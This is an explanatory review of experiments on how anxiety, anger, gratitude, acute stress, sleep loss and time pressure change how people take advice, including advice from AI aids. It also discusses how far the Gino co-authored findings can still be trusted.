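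### Does lower confidence cause the change?

The experimenters manipulated anxiety but only measured confidence, so something else that anxiety changes could explain the effect on advice taking. For example, Brooks mentions that anxious people want the support of others. Following someone's advice might partly satisfy that wish, however confident the judge is.

The link between confidence and the use of advice is also less reliable than the 2012 experiments suggest, in which the standardised coefficients for confidence ranged from −0.46 to −0.74. In *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024) used a similar coin-jar task with 156 adults. They found a correlation of only −0.14, which was not statistically significant, although an exploratory model with more predictors did find the expected negative link.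 In *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, Leon and colleagues describe a study in which more confident people were influenced more by advice, perhaps because they transferred their confidence to it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people were less likely to switch to an AI's answer when they had been confident in their own. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of switching. This is a correlation from just 27 participants.

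To show that confidence is the cause, an experimenter would have to change it directly. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, came close by asking 94 participants to estimate the number of coins in clear or blurred photographs. Blurring lowered confidence from 3.52 to 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 6 and raised the weight of advice from 0.36 to 0.45. But it also tended to make the first estimates less accurate (p = 0.07), which is a good reason to rely more on advice. Even in their analysis, the fall in confidence accounted for only about a quarter of the increase in weight.

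A cleaner manipulation would change how confident people feel without changing how well they perform. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* reports one in a perceptual task, where adjusting what participants saw raised their confidence slightly without changing their accuracy or speed. The participants whose confidence rose most also changed their minds least (r = −0.69). This correlation still compares individuals, but the same method could be used in an experiment on advice.

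Such an experiment would make half of the participants anxious and keep the other half calm, then raise the confidence of some people in each group and lower that of others. If confidence is the cause, anxious people with restored confidence should use advice as calm people do, and calm people with lowered confidence should use it as anxious people do. The experimenter would have to measure confidence before giving any advice, because advice can change it. In the coin-jar study by Leon and colleagues, average confidence was higher after the advice in all three age groups.

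Researchers would also need to measure anxiety again after changing people's confidence. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of blackjack strategy, found that manipulating confidence affected anxiety. If making people doubt themselves also makes them anxious, the effects of self-doubt and anxiety on the use of advice are hard to separate.

The advice in such an experiment should vary in quality, because the existing analyses do not explain why anxious people are worse at telling good advice from bad. They show only that confidence predicts how much advice people use or how good they think it is. Experiment 4 ruled out poor concentration as an explanation for using more advice, but it could not test whether poor concentration makes bad advice harder to spot, because all of its advice was of the same quality. Anxious people may use more advice because they doubt themselves, yet fail to spot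 bad advice because they are too distracted to examine it. If so, restoring their confidence would reduce their use of advice but would not help them spot bad advice.

### Anxious moments, anxious people and anxious decisions

All eight experiments were about state anxiety, which is a passing feeling. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious, and it may not have the same effect. In *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking*, Zhang, Du and Wang (2015) found that an anxiety-inducing film clip led people to give advice more weight. But among 120 students, those with high and low trait anxiety did not differ in how much advice they used. A sample of this size could miss a small difference. Still, the result makes sense, because someone who worries easily may be relaxed while estimating the number of coins in a glass. General temperament may therefore be a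 poor guide to how someone will use advice on a particular day.

In the 2012 experiments, the anxiety was also incidental. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer regard this as a conservative test, because a film about mountain climbing gives nobody a good reason to change how they use advice. Anxiety about the decision itself is harder to judge, because it may contain useful information. Patients choosing between two operations may be anxious partly because they know little about surgery, in which case relying more on the surgeon is sensible.

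The advisor may also cause the anxiety. Brooks gives the example of an estate agent who makes a buyer anxious while recommending a price for a house. If this anxiety works like the anxiety in the experiments, the buyer will give more weight to the agent's figure and be less likely to discount it for the agent's interest in a high price. But the buyer may realise that the agent is causing the anxiety and become angry, which would have the opposite effect.

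## How well the emotion findings hold up

The best-known experiments on anger, gratitude and anxiety come from two papers, published in 2008 and 2012, that Francesca Gino co-wrote. In 2023 Harvard concluded that she had manipulated data in other papers, which she denies. Outside researchers cannot currently reanalyse the original data from these two papers, so confidence in the findings depends largely on a handful of later experiments by other people.

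### What the co-authors reported

Six researchers who had written papers with Gino, including Schweitzer, set up the Many Co-Authors website after Harvard announced its findings. They listed 138 of her papers and asked her 143 co-authors whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study. The six then asked those who answered "yes" or "don't know" whether they had ever had the raw data, and whether they still had the data needed to reproduce the published results. The site publishes the answers and leaves readers to interpret them.

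Schweitzer told Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments in the 2008 paper, and that he does not have what is needed to reproduce the results. His and Brooks's answers about the 2012 paper vary more.

| Experiments in the 2012 paper | Was Gino involved in collecting the data? | Did Brooks ever have the raw data? | Did Schweitzer ever have the raw data? | Does either have data to reproduce the results? |
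|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 5b and 6 | Both say yes | Never | Never | No |
| 4 and 5a | Neither knows | Doesn't know | Never | No |
| 5c | Neither knows | Yes, but not any more | Never | No |

The "don't know" answers matter most for the claim that anxious people are worse at telling good advice from bad. Of the four experiments on that question, only 5a and 5c gave a result that was significant at the usual level, and the co-authors don't know whether Gino was involved in either. If someone else collected the data, doubts about her other work would count for less here. But she may have been involved, and these results can't be checked either.

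Missing data are not evidence of fabrication. Psychologists seldom posted their data in 2008, and a co-author who did not run an experiment may never have handled the raw files. The project also asked Gino's co-authors, not Gino herself, so she may have files they lack. Until someone produces the data, though, other researchers cannot confirm the published figures or check for errors and tampering.

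### The investigation of other papers

The writers of Data Colada, a blog that examines the reliability of research data, took their concerns about Gino's work to Harvard in 2021. According to GBH's *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), the university's investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies to support her hypotheses. Harvard put her on leave in June 2023 and revoked her tenure in May 2025.

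In one of these cases, a forensic firm compared the posted data for a 2020 study with the original file from Gino's account on a survey platform and identified the values that differed (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). Gino disputes Harvard's finding on this study, saying it relied on a timeline of computer files that Harvard's own expert disagreed with. Her co-authors have neither an original file nor a later version for the advice experiments, so they cannot make the same comparison.

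The four papers at issue appeared in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, and neither advice paper is among them. The 2012 paper is one Gino wrote with Max Bazerman, not the anxiety paper. The Harvard Crimson reported that its journal had already retracted it when Harvard asked for an amended notice and retractions of the other three.

Neither journal appears to have retracted, corrected or flagged its advice paper. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which published the anxiety paper, was retracting another of Gino's papers in July 2023, according to Fortune (2023). Data Colada's writers suspected at the time that perhaps dozens more of her papers had problems, but that was a general suspicion, not a finding about these two papers. Many Co-Authors lets authors explain why they have or have not retracted a paper, but nobody has done so there for either one.

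Gino sued Harvard and the bloggers for $25 million. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in 2024, and in November 2026 he ruled for Harvard on all eight claims then before him. He emphasised that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that she wants the judge to revive her breach of contract claim and that Harvard's defamation counterclaim is still pending.

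The counterclaim accuses Gino of giving Harvard a falsified dataset to rebut the allegations. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report by Harvard's forensic expert, who concluded that someone had manually backdated the file. Simonsohn writes for Data Colada and co-founded Many Co-Authors. Gino has not withdrawn her claims about the file. If data from the advice experiments turned up now, researchers would also have to establish when those files were made.

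### New tests of anger and gratitude

Leon and colleagues set out to retest the effects of anger and gratitude on the use of advice in 132 Australians aged 19 to 89. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, and have posted the data. Participants estimated the number of coins in twelve jars. They then wrote about a time when someone had made them angry or grateful, or about a normal weekday, and revised their estimates after seeing advice.

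The writing task failed to produce the emotions. On a five-point scale, averaged over the ratings before and after the task, the anger group rated its anger 0.32 points lower than the control group did (p = 0.08), and the gratitude group rated its gratitude 0.37 points lower (p = 0.11). The experiment therefore did not test whether anger reduces the use of advice, so it would be wrong to count it as a failed replication.

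Leon and colleagues suspect that people taking part at home were too distracted. The feelings may also have faded, because participants rated them only after revising twelve estimates, whereas Gino and Schweitzer's students revised three.

Leon and colleagues then measured overall mood by subtracting each person's negative feelings from their positive ones. People in a better mood thought the advice was more accurate, and people who thought the advice was more accurate used it more. But mood did not correlate with the use of advice. A sample of 132 would usually reveal a correlation of about 0.24 or more, so a weaker correlation is still possible.

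Kalker did induce anger and gratitude. In her master's thesis at the University of Vienna, 151 online participants estimated the weights of five people in photographs and wrote about an experience that had made them angry or grateful, or about a normal day. They then received advice that was in fact the true weight of each person in the photographs. The anger group rated its anger at 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 1.2 in the neutral group. These ratings are close to those in Gino and Schweitzer's first experiment.

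Kalker also asked the angry and grateful participants to imagine that the advice came from the person they had written about. This should have made the effect larger. When Tzioti gave students a similar instruction in her coffee-sales experiment, the grateful ones gave the advice 0.34 more weight than the angry ones. Kalker calculated the difference in two ways, and both results were much smaller than Tzioti's.

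| Mean weight of advice in Kalker's experiment | Anger | Neutral | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out estimates that moved away from the advice | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Counting those estimates as negative | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The emotions fall in the same order that Gino and Schweitzer reported, but the differences are not statistically significant in either row. The second row is the fairer test, because anger may drive people away from advice. The gap between gratitude and anger in that row is 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.16, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. Gino and Schweitzer found gaps of 0.38 and 0.34, far above this range.

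Anger's own effect is harder to rule out because the original effect was small. Kalker's data are compatible with a drop in the weight given to advice as large as the one Gino and Schweitzer reported, about 0.09. Given how much the weights varied in her experiment, a study would need roughly 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. Kalker had 50 per group, and Gino and Schweitzer had about 36.

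Kalker's result has two limitations. Her participants earned 85 cents each and may not have taken the instruction about the advisor seriously, especially since they had been told the advice came from another participant. The neutral group also felt quite grateful, at 4.3 out of 8, which makes it a poor baseline for gratitude. The baseline problem does not affect the comparison between gratitude and anger, where the ratings differed sharply.

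Kalker also compared each person's feelings with their use of advice. The weight given to advice rose by 0.017 for each point of gratitude, as Gino and Schweitzer would expect, but also by 0.013 for each point of anger. Both increases were statistically significant. Perhaps people who took the writing task seriously had stronger feelings of either kind and also paid more attention to the advice.

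The thesis mainly tested whether emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and manage emotions, protects people from these effects. Emotional intelligence made no detectable difference, but the emotions had changed the use of advice so little that there was hardly any effect to protect against.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2008 experiments with the original film clips. If the gratitude effect is as large as the published figures suggest, a replication would need only about 20 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

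### New tests of anxiety

The claim that anxiety increases the use of advice has held up better. Zhang, Du and Wang's *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* supports it with a film-clip experiment on 127 students (p < 0.01).

If the wish for support that Brooks mentions explains the effect, an advisor who seems benevolent should influence anxious people especially strongly. The students in this experiment did use more advice from a benevolent advisor than from one who seemed less so, but the difference was not detectably larger among the anxious students. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that anxious people follow advice for comfort, although one of its size could easily miss a larger difference among anxious people.

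Zhang, Du and Wang varied the advisor's benevolence but not the quality of the advice, so their experiment could not show whether anxiety affects people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A separate laboratory experiment on forecasting tested this. Anxious people again relied on advice more than people in a neutral state. When the data they were forecasting had no stable average, people in a neutral state used good advice more than bad advice, while anxious people did not distinguish between them. This difference between the groups disappeared when the data had a stable average, perhaps because bad advice is then easier to spot.

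If that explanation is right, anxiety impairs people's ability to tell good advice from bad only when they have little to compare the advice with. The students in the 2012 paper who guessed the value of coins in a jar also had little to go on.

### Mood and advice from AI

All of these experiments presented the advice as coming from a person or left its source unstated. Shu, Jia and He (2026), in *Who Listens to AI?*, compared human and AI advisors. They measured attachment anxiety, a lasting insecurity about close relationships, in 196 people. The participants then estimated a person's weight from a photograph and received advice from either a human or an AI. People with more attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, but they used human advice no more than others did.

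A second experiment prompted 248 people to think about secure, anxious or avoidant attachment and found the same pattern. Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to people who fear rejection because it offers support without the social threat. They warn that such people may accept wrong answers from AI, but the experiments measured how much advice people used, not whether they could spot errors.

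These results differ from the finding that people in anxious moods relied more on advice from other people. But attachment anxiety is a worry about being abandoned, not a mood, and someone who has it may feel calm while guessing a stranger's weight. The results therefore cannot show whether a frightened person would rely more on an AI.

*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (2026), a doctoral dissertation, examines whether happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear change how far people trust and rely on a decision aid for screening x-rays, and how they react when the aid makes errors. Its abstract reports a null result, even though the experiment did induce some of the emotions. *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?* (Lammert, 2025) argues that research on AI explanations still needs to consider users' emotions more. The same is true of research on AI advice generally.

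### What remains without the two papers

The table ranks the main claims by how much support they have without the 2008 and 2012 papers, starting with the best supported.

| Claim | Remaining evidence |
|---|---|
| A passing state of anxiety increases the use of advice | The film-clip experiment in *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking* and the forecasting experiment both support it |
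| Anger at others reduces the use of advice, and gratitude increases it | De Hooge and colleagues support it; Tzioti supports it only when the advisor was part of the event; Kalker found no significant difference |
| Anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad | The forecasting experiment supports it for unstable data only |
| Anger works through trust, and anxiety through low self-confidence | Dunn and Schweitzer show that anger lowers trust; nobody else has tested either chain from emotion to advice |
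| Gratitude doubles the weight of advice | None, and Kalker found a far smaller difference |

The anxiety finding ranks first because two separate teams found the effect. There are more experiments on anger and gratitude, but almost all the supportive results come from de Hooge, Tzioti and Verlegh, who worked together. Kalker, who was not part of that group, found little effect. The published evidence may also look stronger than it should, because journals tend to prefer positive findings. Kalker's result and the null result on the x-ray aid both come from student theses, which universities usually archive whatever the outcome.

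The sizes of the effects are much less certain than their directions. An advisor to an anxious leader has some reason to expect more influence than usual, but without the 2012 paper has little basis for estimating how much more.

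## Acute stress and lost sleep

Acute stress often comes with anxiety, but it also involves a hormonal response that can outlast the anxiety. A crisis tends to stress leaders and their subordinates at the same time. Researchers have made two opposing predictions about how this changes the way the two groups treat each other's opinions.

### Two predictions about leaders

The centralisation hypothesis holds that leaders under threat keep decisions to themselves. It is part of a broader theory about individuals, groups and organisations that Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. When something threatens people's vital interests, they attend to fewer sources of information, and control passes to fewer people nearer the top. Both changes make familiar responses more likely. The theory came from a review of earlier research. DeBode,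 Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed later work and found that the theory had become popular but developed little. Researchers still need to establish which threats make people rigid, and under what conditions.

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, reasoned that if stress centralises authority in a small group, subordinates should defer more to the leader and the leader should reject more of what they say. The rival receptivity hypothesis holds that everyone, including the leader, listens more under stress.

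Older studies supported both views. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups in a crisis accepted their leader's suggestions more readily. Torrance saw the same deference in military teams, but their leaders also asked for others' judgements more often. Lanzetta found that groups of four under stress asked for opinions more and competed less for leadership. Both hypotheses predict that subordinates will defer more, so they can be told apart only by how leaders behave.

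### The tear-gas experiment

Driskell and Salas tested the two hypotheses on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student watched a recording of a partner he believed he was meeting over closed-circuit television. The partner was either Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the student, or Seaman Webster, who ranked below him.

The task had 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns. The student chose the pattern that seemed to contain more white, saw the partner's choice and then made a final choice. There was no right answer, because in earlier tests people had picked each pattern about half the time. The experimenters made the partner disagree with the student on most slides.

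Students in the stress condition expected a small amount of tear gas to enter the room while they worked. The room had warning signs and exhaust vents, and the students knew and disliked a similar training drill. The experimenters never released any gas. These students also learned that only their own final answers would count towards the team's score. Driskell and Salas define acute stress as a threat combined with greater responsibility, so they introduced both.

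The table shows the share of disagreements in which students kept their own choice.

| | No stress | Acute stress |
|---|---|---|
| Partner of higher rank | 0.570 | 0.411 |
| Partner of lower rank | 0.733 | 0.595 |

Students gave way more often under stress (p < 0.001), and the size of the increase did not detectably differ by rank (p = 0.79). Senior students gave way in 27% of disagreements when calm and in about 40% under stress, almost as often as calm students gave way to a superior (43%).

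### What the experiment shows about leaders

The senior students did the opposite of what the centralisation hypothesis predicts. But they were leaders only in rank. They did not command their partners and had no plans of their own to defend. Driskell and Salas suggest that leaders of small groups may listen to everyone because they have no other source of information, while the head of a large organisation may still centralise decisions and rely on a few trusted subordinates. A two-person experiment cannot test this, because the leader has only one person to listen to.

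Driskell and Salas consider it generally good for leaders to take in more of what their team tells them. But their task had no right answers, so the experiment also could not measure the students' accuracy or how well they could tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Stress may also have made the students careless. People who answer at random keep their first choice half the time, so carelessness would move all the figures towards 0.5. It cannot explain why the junior students fell to 0.411. It could explain some of the senior students' fall to 0.595, but it could explain the whole fall only if they answered at random in about six out of ten disagreements.

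Another limitation is that the recorded partner always gave an opinion. Real subordinates may keep quiet, in which case a captain's willingness to listen is of little use. Driskell and Salas cite observations that junior members of flight crews become more hesitant to question the captain in an emergency, and sometimes withhold valuable information. In a 1971 simulator study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take over.

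An experiment with 27 three-person teams whose members could talk to each other supports the centralisation hypothesis. The teams worked on a complex planning problem, some under the threat that the oxygen level in the room might fall. In the threatened teams, leaders were more controlling, and members discussed less and supported each other less. This only partly conflicts with the tear-gas result, because the two experiments measured different things. A leader under stress might cut a discussion short and still defer more often to the opinions they hear.

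### A stress test with no detectable effect

Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, also expected people under stress to rely more on others, but found no sign of it. Half of the 140 participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test for Groups, a standard laboratory method for producing stress. They spoke for two minutes as if at a job interview, then counted down from 4578 in steps of 17 for a minute. Two people in white coats sat beside a video camera, watching without expression and taking notes. The control group read a scientific text aloud together in low voices and counted in easy steps.

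The test produced stress. Cortisol almost doubled in the stressed group and fell slightly in the control group. The stressed participants also felt worse and more nervous. Their heart rate was about ten beats a minute higher during the test, but some readings were missing and the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066).

Before and after the test, participants guessed which of two bags a computer had chosen. One bag held mostly blue marbles and the other mostly yellow. The computer showed each participant a few marbles from the chosen bag, one at a time, and the participant moved a slider to show how likely each bag was. For example, if the blue bag held ten blue marbles and five yellow, a first blue marble made that bag two thirds likely. Each participant then saw which bag one or more of the others thought more likely, and moved the slider again.

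Cingl compared how the two groups' answers changed after the stress test. Stress changed the response to other people's choices, relative to the response to the marbles, by −0.015 points on a 0-to-100 slider (standard error 0.945, 95% confidence interval about −1.9 to 1.8). Stress also had no detectable effect on the response to the marbles (−0.046 points, standard error 0.959) or on how close the answers came to the correct probabilities.

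According to Cingl, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 to 0.16 standard deviations, which is usually considered small and corresponds to about 2.6 points on the slider. How much that rules out depends on how far other people's choices normally moved the slider. If they moved it by 10 points, stress would have had to change the movement by about a quarter for the experiment to detect it reliably. In the tear-gas experiment, stress made junior students give way 37% more often and senior students 52% more often. The slider experiment would probably have detected a proportional increase that large, but it might have missed a smaller one.

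Two effects of stress might also have cancelled each other out. Stress may have made participants keener to follow the group but also more doubtful of the group's choices, since they knew that some of the others had gone through the stress test too. Cingl also suggests that after completing five rounds before the stress test, participants may have been updating their answers by habit, which stress seems to disrupt less than deliberate reasoning.

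### Why the two results differ

| | Driskell and Salas | Cingl |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Tear gas, expected during the task | Public speaking and arithmetic, over before the task |
| **Evidence of stress** | Students' own ratings | Cortisol, heart rate and mood |
| **Responsibility** | One student's answers counted for the whole team | Each participant earned money from their own answers |
| **Source of advice** | One partner of known rank | Anonymous fellow participants |
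| **Task** | No right answer | Correct probability follows from the evidence |
| **Measure** | Keeping or changing a choice after a disagreement | Position of a slider |

The students in Driskell and Salas's study who expected gas reported feeling more panicky, so Cingl is too harsh in criticising the study for giving no evidence of stress. But without physical measurements, nobody can tell how strong the stress was. If it was weak, something else must have produced the large effect, and responsibility is an obvious candidate. People whose answers alone decide the team's score have a reason to consult a partner, and may also want to share the blame. An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving some people only the threat and others only the responsibility.

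The timing of the threat may matter just as much. The Navy students made their choices while still waiting for the gas. Cingl's participants had already finished the stress test, and their heart rates no longer differed from the control group's, although their cortisol was still high.

Buckert, Oechssler and Schwieren (2014), in *Imitation under stress*, also kept participants under pressure during the task. Participants played a repeated market game against each other, and some had a time limit or a second task to do at the same time. Both kinds of pressure could raise physiological stress, and players shifted towards imitating others. However, a deadline can encourage copying simply because copying is quick.

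The task and the measure could explain some of the difference too. People looking at two nearly identical checkerboards have little evidence except their partner's opinion, while people who have seen marbles from the bag have evidence of their own. Driskell and Salas suggest that people compare their views with others' when they have no objective standard, and do so more under threat. They also counted only the cases in which the partners disagreed, where a partner's influence is easiest to see. Cingl's slider recorded smaller changes, but the analysis averaged over cases in which the other participants agreed and cases in which they disagreed.

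Cingl's result is not unusual for stress that ends before the task begins. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* describes an experiment in which 42 people took the Trier test. Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of their decisions, but stress combined with time pressure did affect it.

### Cortisol and warnings

One experiment found that stress can make people listen less to a health warning. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) gave half of their participants the Trier test and the other half a calm version. All participants then read six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. They rated their concern about it from 0 to 100 before reading and again at the end of the session. Among the 141 people in the analysis, concern rose by 23 points in the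 control group and by 11 in the stressed group (p = 0.001).

Popovic and colleagues calculated the articles' influence like a weight of advice. Of the statements in the articles that took a side, 81% were negative, so the researchers treated a rating of 81 as full adoption of the articles' view. The control group's average rating rose from 26 to 50, a weight of 0.43. The stressed group's average rose from 33 to 44, a weight of 0.23.

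These weights are rough, because a text with 81% negative statements does not recommend a concern of exactly 81. The stressed participants' smaller change could also reflect forgetting as well as discounting, since stress affects memory. All participants had time to forget, because they read for 18 minutes and then had 17 minutes to write to another person about triclosan before giving their second rating.

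The effect seems to depend more on cortisol than on feeling stressed. Participants whose cortisol rose more tended to change their ratings less (r = −0.30), and in a mediation analysis the rise in cortisol accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference between the groups. But participants who felt more stressed were more concerned about triclosan, both before and after reading. In the stressed group, the feeling of stress faded quickly after the test, while cortisol stayed high for the rest of the session. Popovic and colleagues suggest that cortisol helps the body calm down after a threat, partly by making people pay less attention to bad news.

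The stress was unrelated to triclosan, and Popovic and colleagues think people might become more alert to a warning if the danger it describes is what frightens them. *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* offers some support. People often take in good news more readily than bad, but the study found that this bias was smaller in more anxious people, including among firefighters on duty in Colorado (r = −0.51). In an earlier experiment in the study, changes in anxiety and skin conductance predicted how much people used bad news, but changes in cortisol did not. The firefighter result is a correlation in a small sample, so it does not show that anxiety caused the difference.

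Who gives the advice may also matter. Stress does not consistently make people more or less cooperative, and a team led by Laura Oswald of the University of Freiburg examined whether the other person's role explains why. According to PsyPost's *a new study explains why stress makes us both cooperative and defensive*, the team expected people who had just taken the Trier test to treat a fellow participant as an ally and to be more defensive towards an evaluator who had helped to cause the stress. The 121 participants did treat the two differently. But all of them had taken the test, so there was no calm group for comparison, and the experiment did not measure the use of advice. The result still resembles Tzioti's finding that the effect of anger depended on whether the advisor was involved in causing it.

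### Advice after a night without sleep

Long crises also deprive people of sleep. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake for 24 hours and let another 50 sleep normally. The students then estimated 30 flight distances between European cities. For each estimate, they received advice from one of two earlier participants and knew which one it came from. One advisor had supposedly ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The first advisor's estimates were off by 16% on average and the second's by 55%.

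| | Rested | Sleep-deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, both advisors together | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Weight of advice, advisor ranked 7th | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Weight of advice, advisor ranked 52nd | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Average error of first estimates | 46% | 52% |
| Reduction in error, advisor ranked 7th (percentage points) | 19.9 | 26.9 |
| Reduction in error, advisor ranked 52nd (percentage points) | 8.3 | 4.7 |

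The sleep-deprived students used more advice overall, but the increase was clear only for the mediocre advisor and was not statistically significant for the better one (p = 0.12). The gap between the weights they gave the two advisors shrank from 0.25 to 0.19, so sleep loss made them slightly less discerning. They cannot have confused the advisors, because they saw each time which one was giving the advice. Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired people may deliberately rely on others to compensate for their tiredness.

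Relying more on both advisors was reasonable. Based on the average errors, the formula for the best weight gives roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for the mediocre advisor and about 0.9 for the better one, and both groups gave both advisors less weight than that. With the better advisor, the sleep-deprived students improved enough to match the accuracy of the rested ones, with final errors of 23% and 24%. With the mediocre advisor, they improved no more than the rested students, even though they used the advice more.

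Häusser and colleagues did not measure confidence, so they could not test whether sleep loss affects the use of advice by causing self-doubt, as anxiety seems to. They also paid the sleep-deprived students €80 and the others €20. The extra money compensated for the night awake, but it may also have made those students more willing to go along with whatever they were offered in the experiment.

Sleep loss had a different effect in an experiment with a decision aid. Thirty-two engineering students ran a simulated life-support system, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When a fault occurred, the aid proposed a diagnosis, which the students could check against the system's readings. Its diagnoses were all correct until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong one.

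Seven of the 16 students who met this error during the day followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. Following it is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a decision aid more than its accuracy warrants. The tired students had checked the aid more carefully throughout. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. The difference in how many students followed the wrong diagnosis rests on a single error and a few students, but an exact test on the counts gives p = 0.04.

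While taking this extra care at night, the students reported more effort and responded more slowly to a secondary task. The experiment also compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that could also repair them. With the more automated aid, students performed as well at night as during the day, but those who had used it at night had more trouble when they had to manage faults on their own again.

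These results are consistent with each other if tired people know they are impaired and compensate however they can. The students estimating distances could not check any figure, so they could only rely more on the advisor. The students running the life-support system could check each diagnosis, and the experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect. They had also practised for hours, so they knew which readings to look at. A tired person without that training, or without access to the evidence behind a recommendation, might be less careful.

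A tired person may also accept advice but carry it out incorrectly. In *Sleep deprivation and its effects on communication during individual and collaborative tasks*, a study of 183 people, sleep-deprived participants were slower and less accurate when they followed another person's instructions for building an abstract model. Performance improved when the sleep-deprived person gave the instructions.

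## Time pressure before and after the advice

Time pressure can make people follow advice more or less closely, depending on whether it comes before or after the advice. People who have had little time to form their own view can rely on the advice instead, while those who have already formed a view tend to keep it if they have little time to reconsider. Many experiments shorten the whole task and so mix the two effects, which helps to explain why their results seem to disagree.

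### Where the limit falls

In a judge-advisor experiment, researchers can limit the time people have to view the problem, make a first judgement or revise that judgement after getting advice. The limit can be as short as 2 seconds to look at a pair of faces or as long as 10 minutes to write an essay with a chatbot.

Whether a time limit changes how much a judge should rely on advice depends on which step it shortens. The best weight to put on advice is J / (J + A), where J is the judge's error variance and A is the advisor's. If the two start out equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If a rushed first estimate doubles J and leaves A unchanged, the best weight rises to 0.67, so it makes sense to rely more on the advice. Shortening the time for revision changes neither J nor A, so the best weight stays at 0.5. Judges who keep their first estimate because they have run out of time lose whatever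 accuracy the advice would have added.

This assumes that the deadline does not affect the advisor. A computer that answers in a fraction of a second is as accurate as before, but a human advisor who shares the deadline may become less accurate too. If both error variances double, the best weight goes back to 0.5.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately limited the time people had before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants solved spatial reasoning problems and estimated quantities, giving a first answer without help and a final answer after seeing the suggestion. They followed the suggestions more often when they had longer for the final answer. The effect of having less time for the first answer depended on the task. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs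 in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, interpreted the same results as showing that less time for the final answer usually reduced reliance on the AI, while less time for the first answer did not consistently increase it.

Cao and colleagues also found that participants tended to keep their first answers. A short revision period therefore adds to the egocentric discounting people show even when they are not in a hurry.

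### A short first look

The clearest evidence on rushed first looks comes from face matching, a task that border officers perform. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The faces disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw a facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final one, with no time limit on their responses.

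The experimenters simulated the system by taking the answers of a real neural network, which had been correct on all 78 pairs, and reversing six of them, two for each viewing time. This made the simulated system 92.3% accurate, and participants knew this.

| Viewing time | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Gain (percentage points) | Trials on which people changed their decision | Fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
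|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% | 31% |

The percentages for first answers are calculated from the published averages. The last column shows how much accuracy fell from first to final answers, as a share of first-answer accuracy.

The system helped people most when they had seen the faces only briefly. The gain after 2 seconds was significantly larger than the gain after 10 seconds (p = 0.005), although the difference was small (d = 0.24, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). People also changed their decisions more often after the shortest viewing time.

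Part of this increase arises because people make more mistakes after a shorter look, so they disagree more often with an accurate system and have more chances to switch. Based on the published figures, people disagreed with the system roughly a tenth more often after 2 seconds than after 10, and changed their decisions a fifth more often. They switched in about half of all disagreements after the short look and in slightly under half after the long one, so the rushed first look made them only a little more willing to defer.

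When the system was wrong, final answers were less accurate than first answers at every viewing time. The drop looked larger after 2 or 5 seconds of viewing than after 10, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). With only two wrong verdicts per viewing time, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. An earlier experiment by the same team, using easier faces, showed the predicted pattern, but its effects were not significant either.

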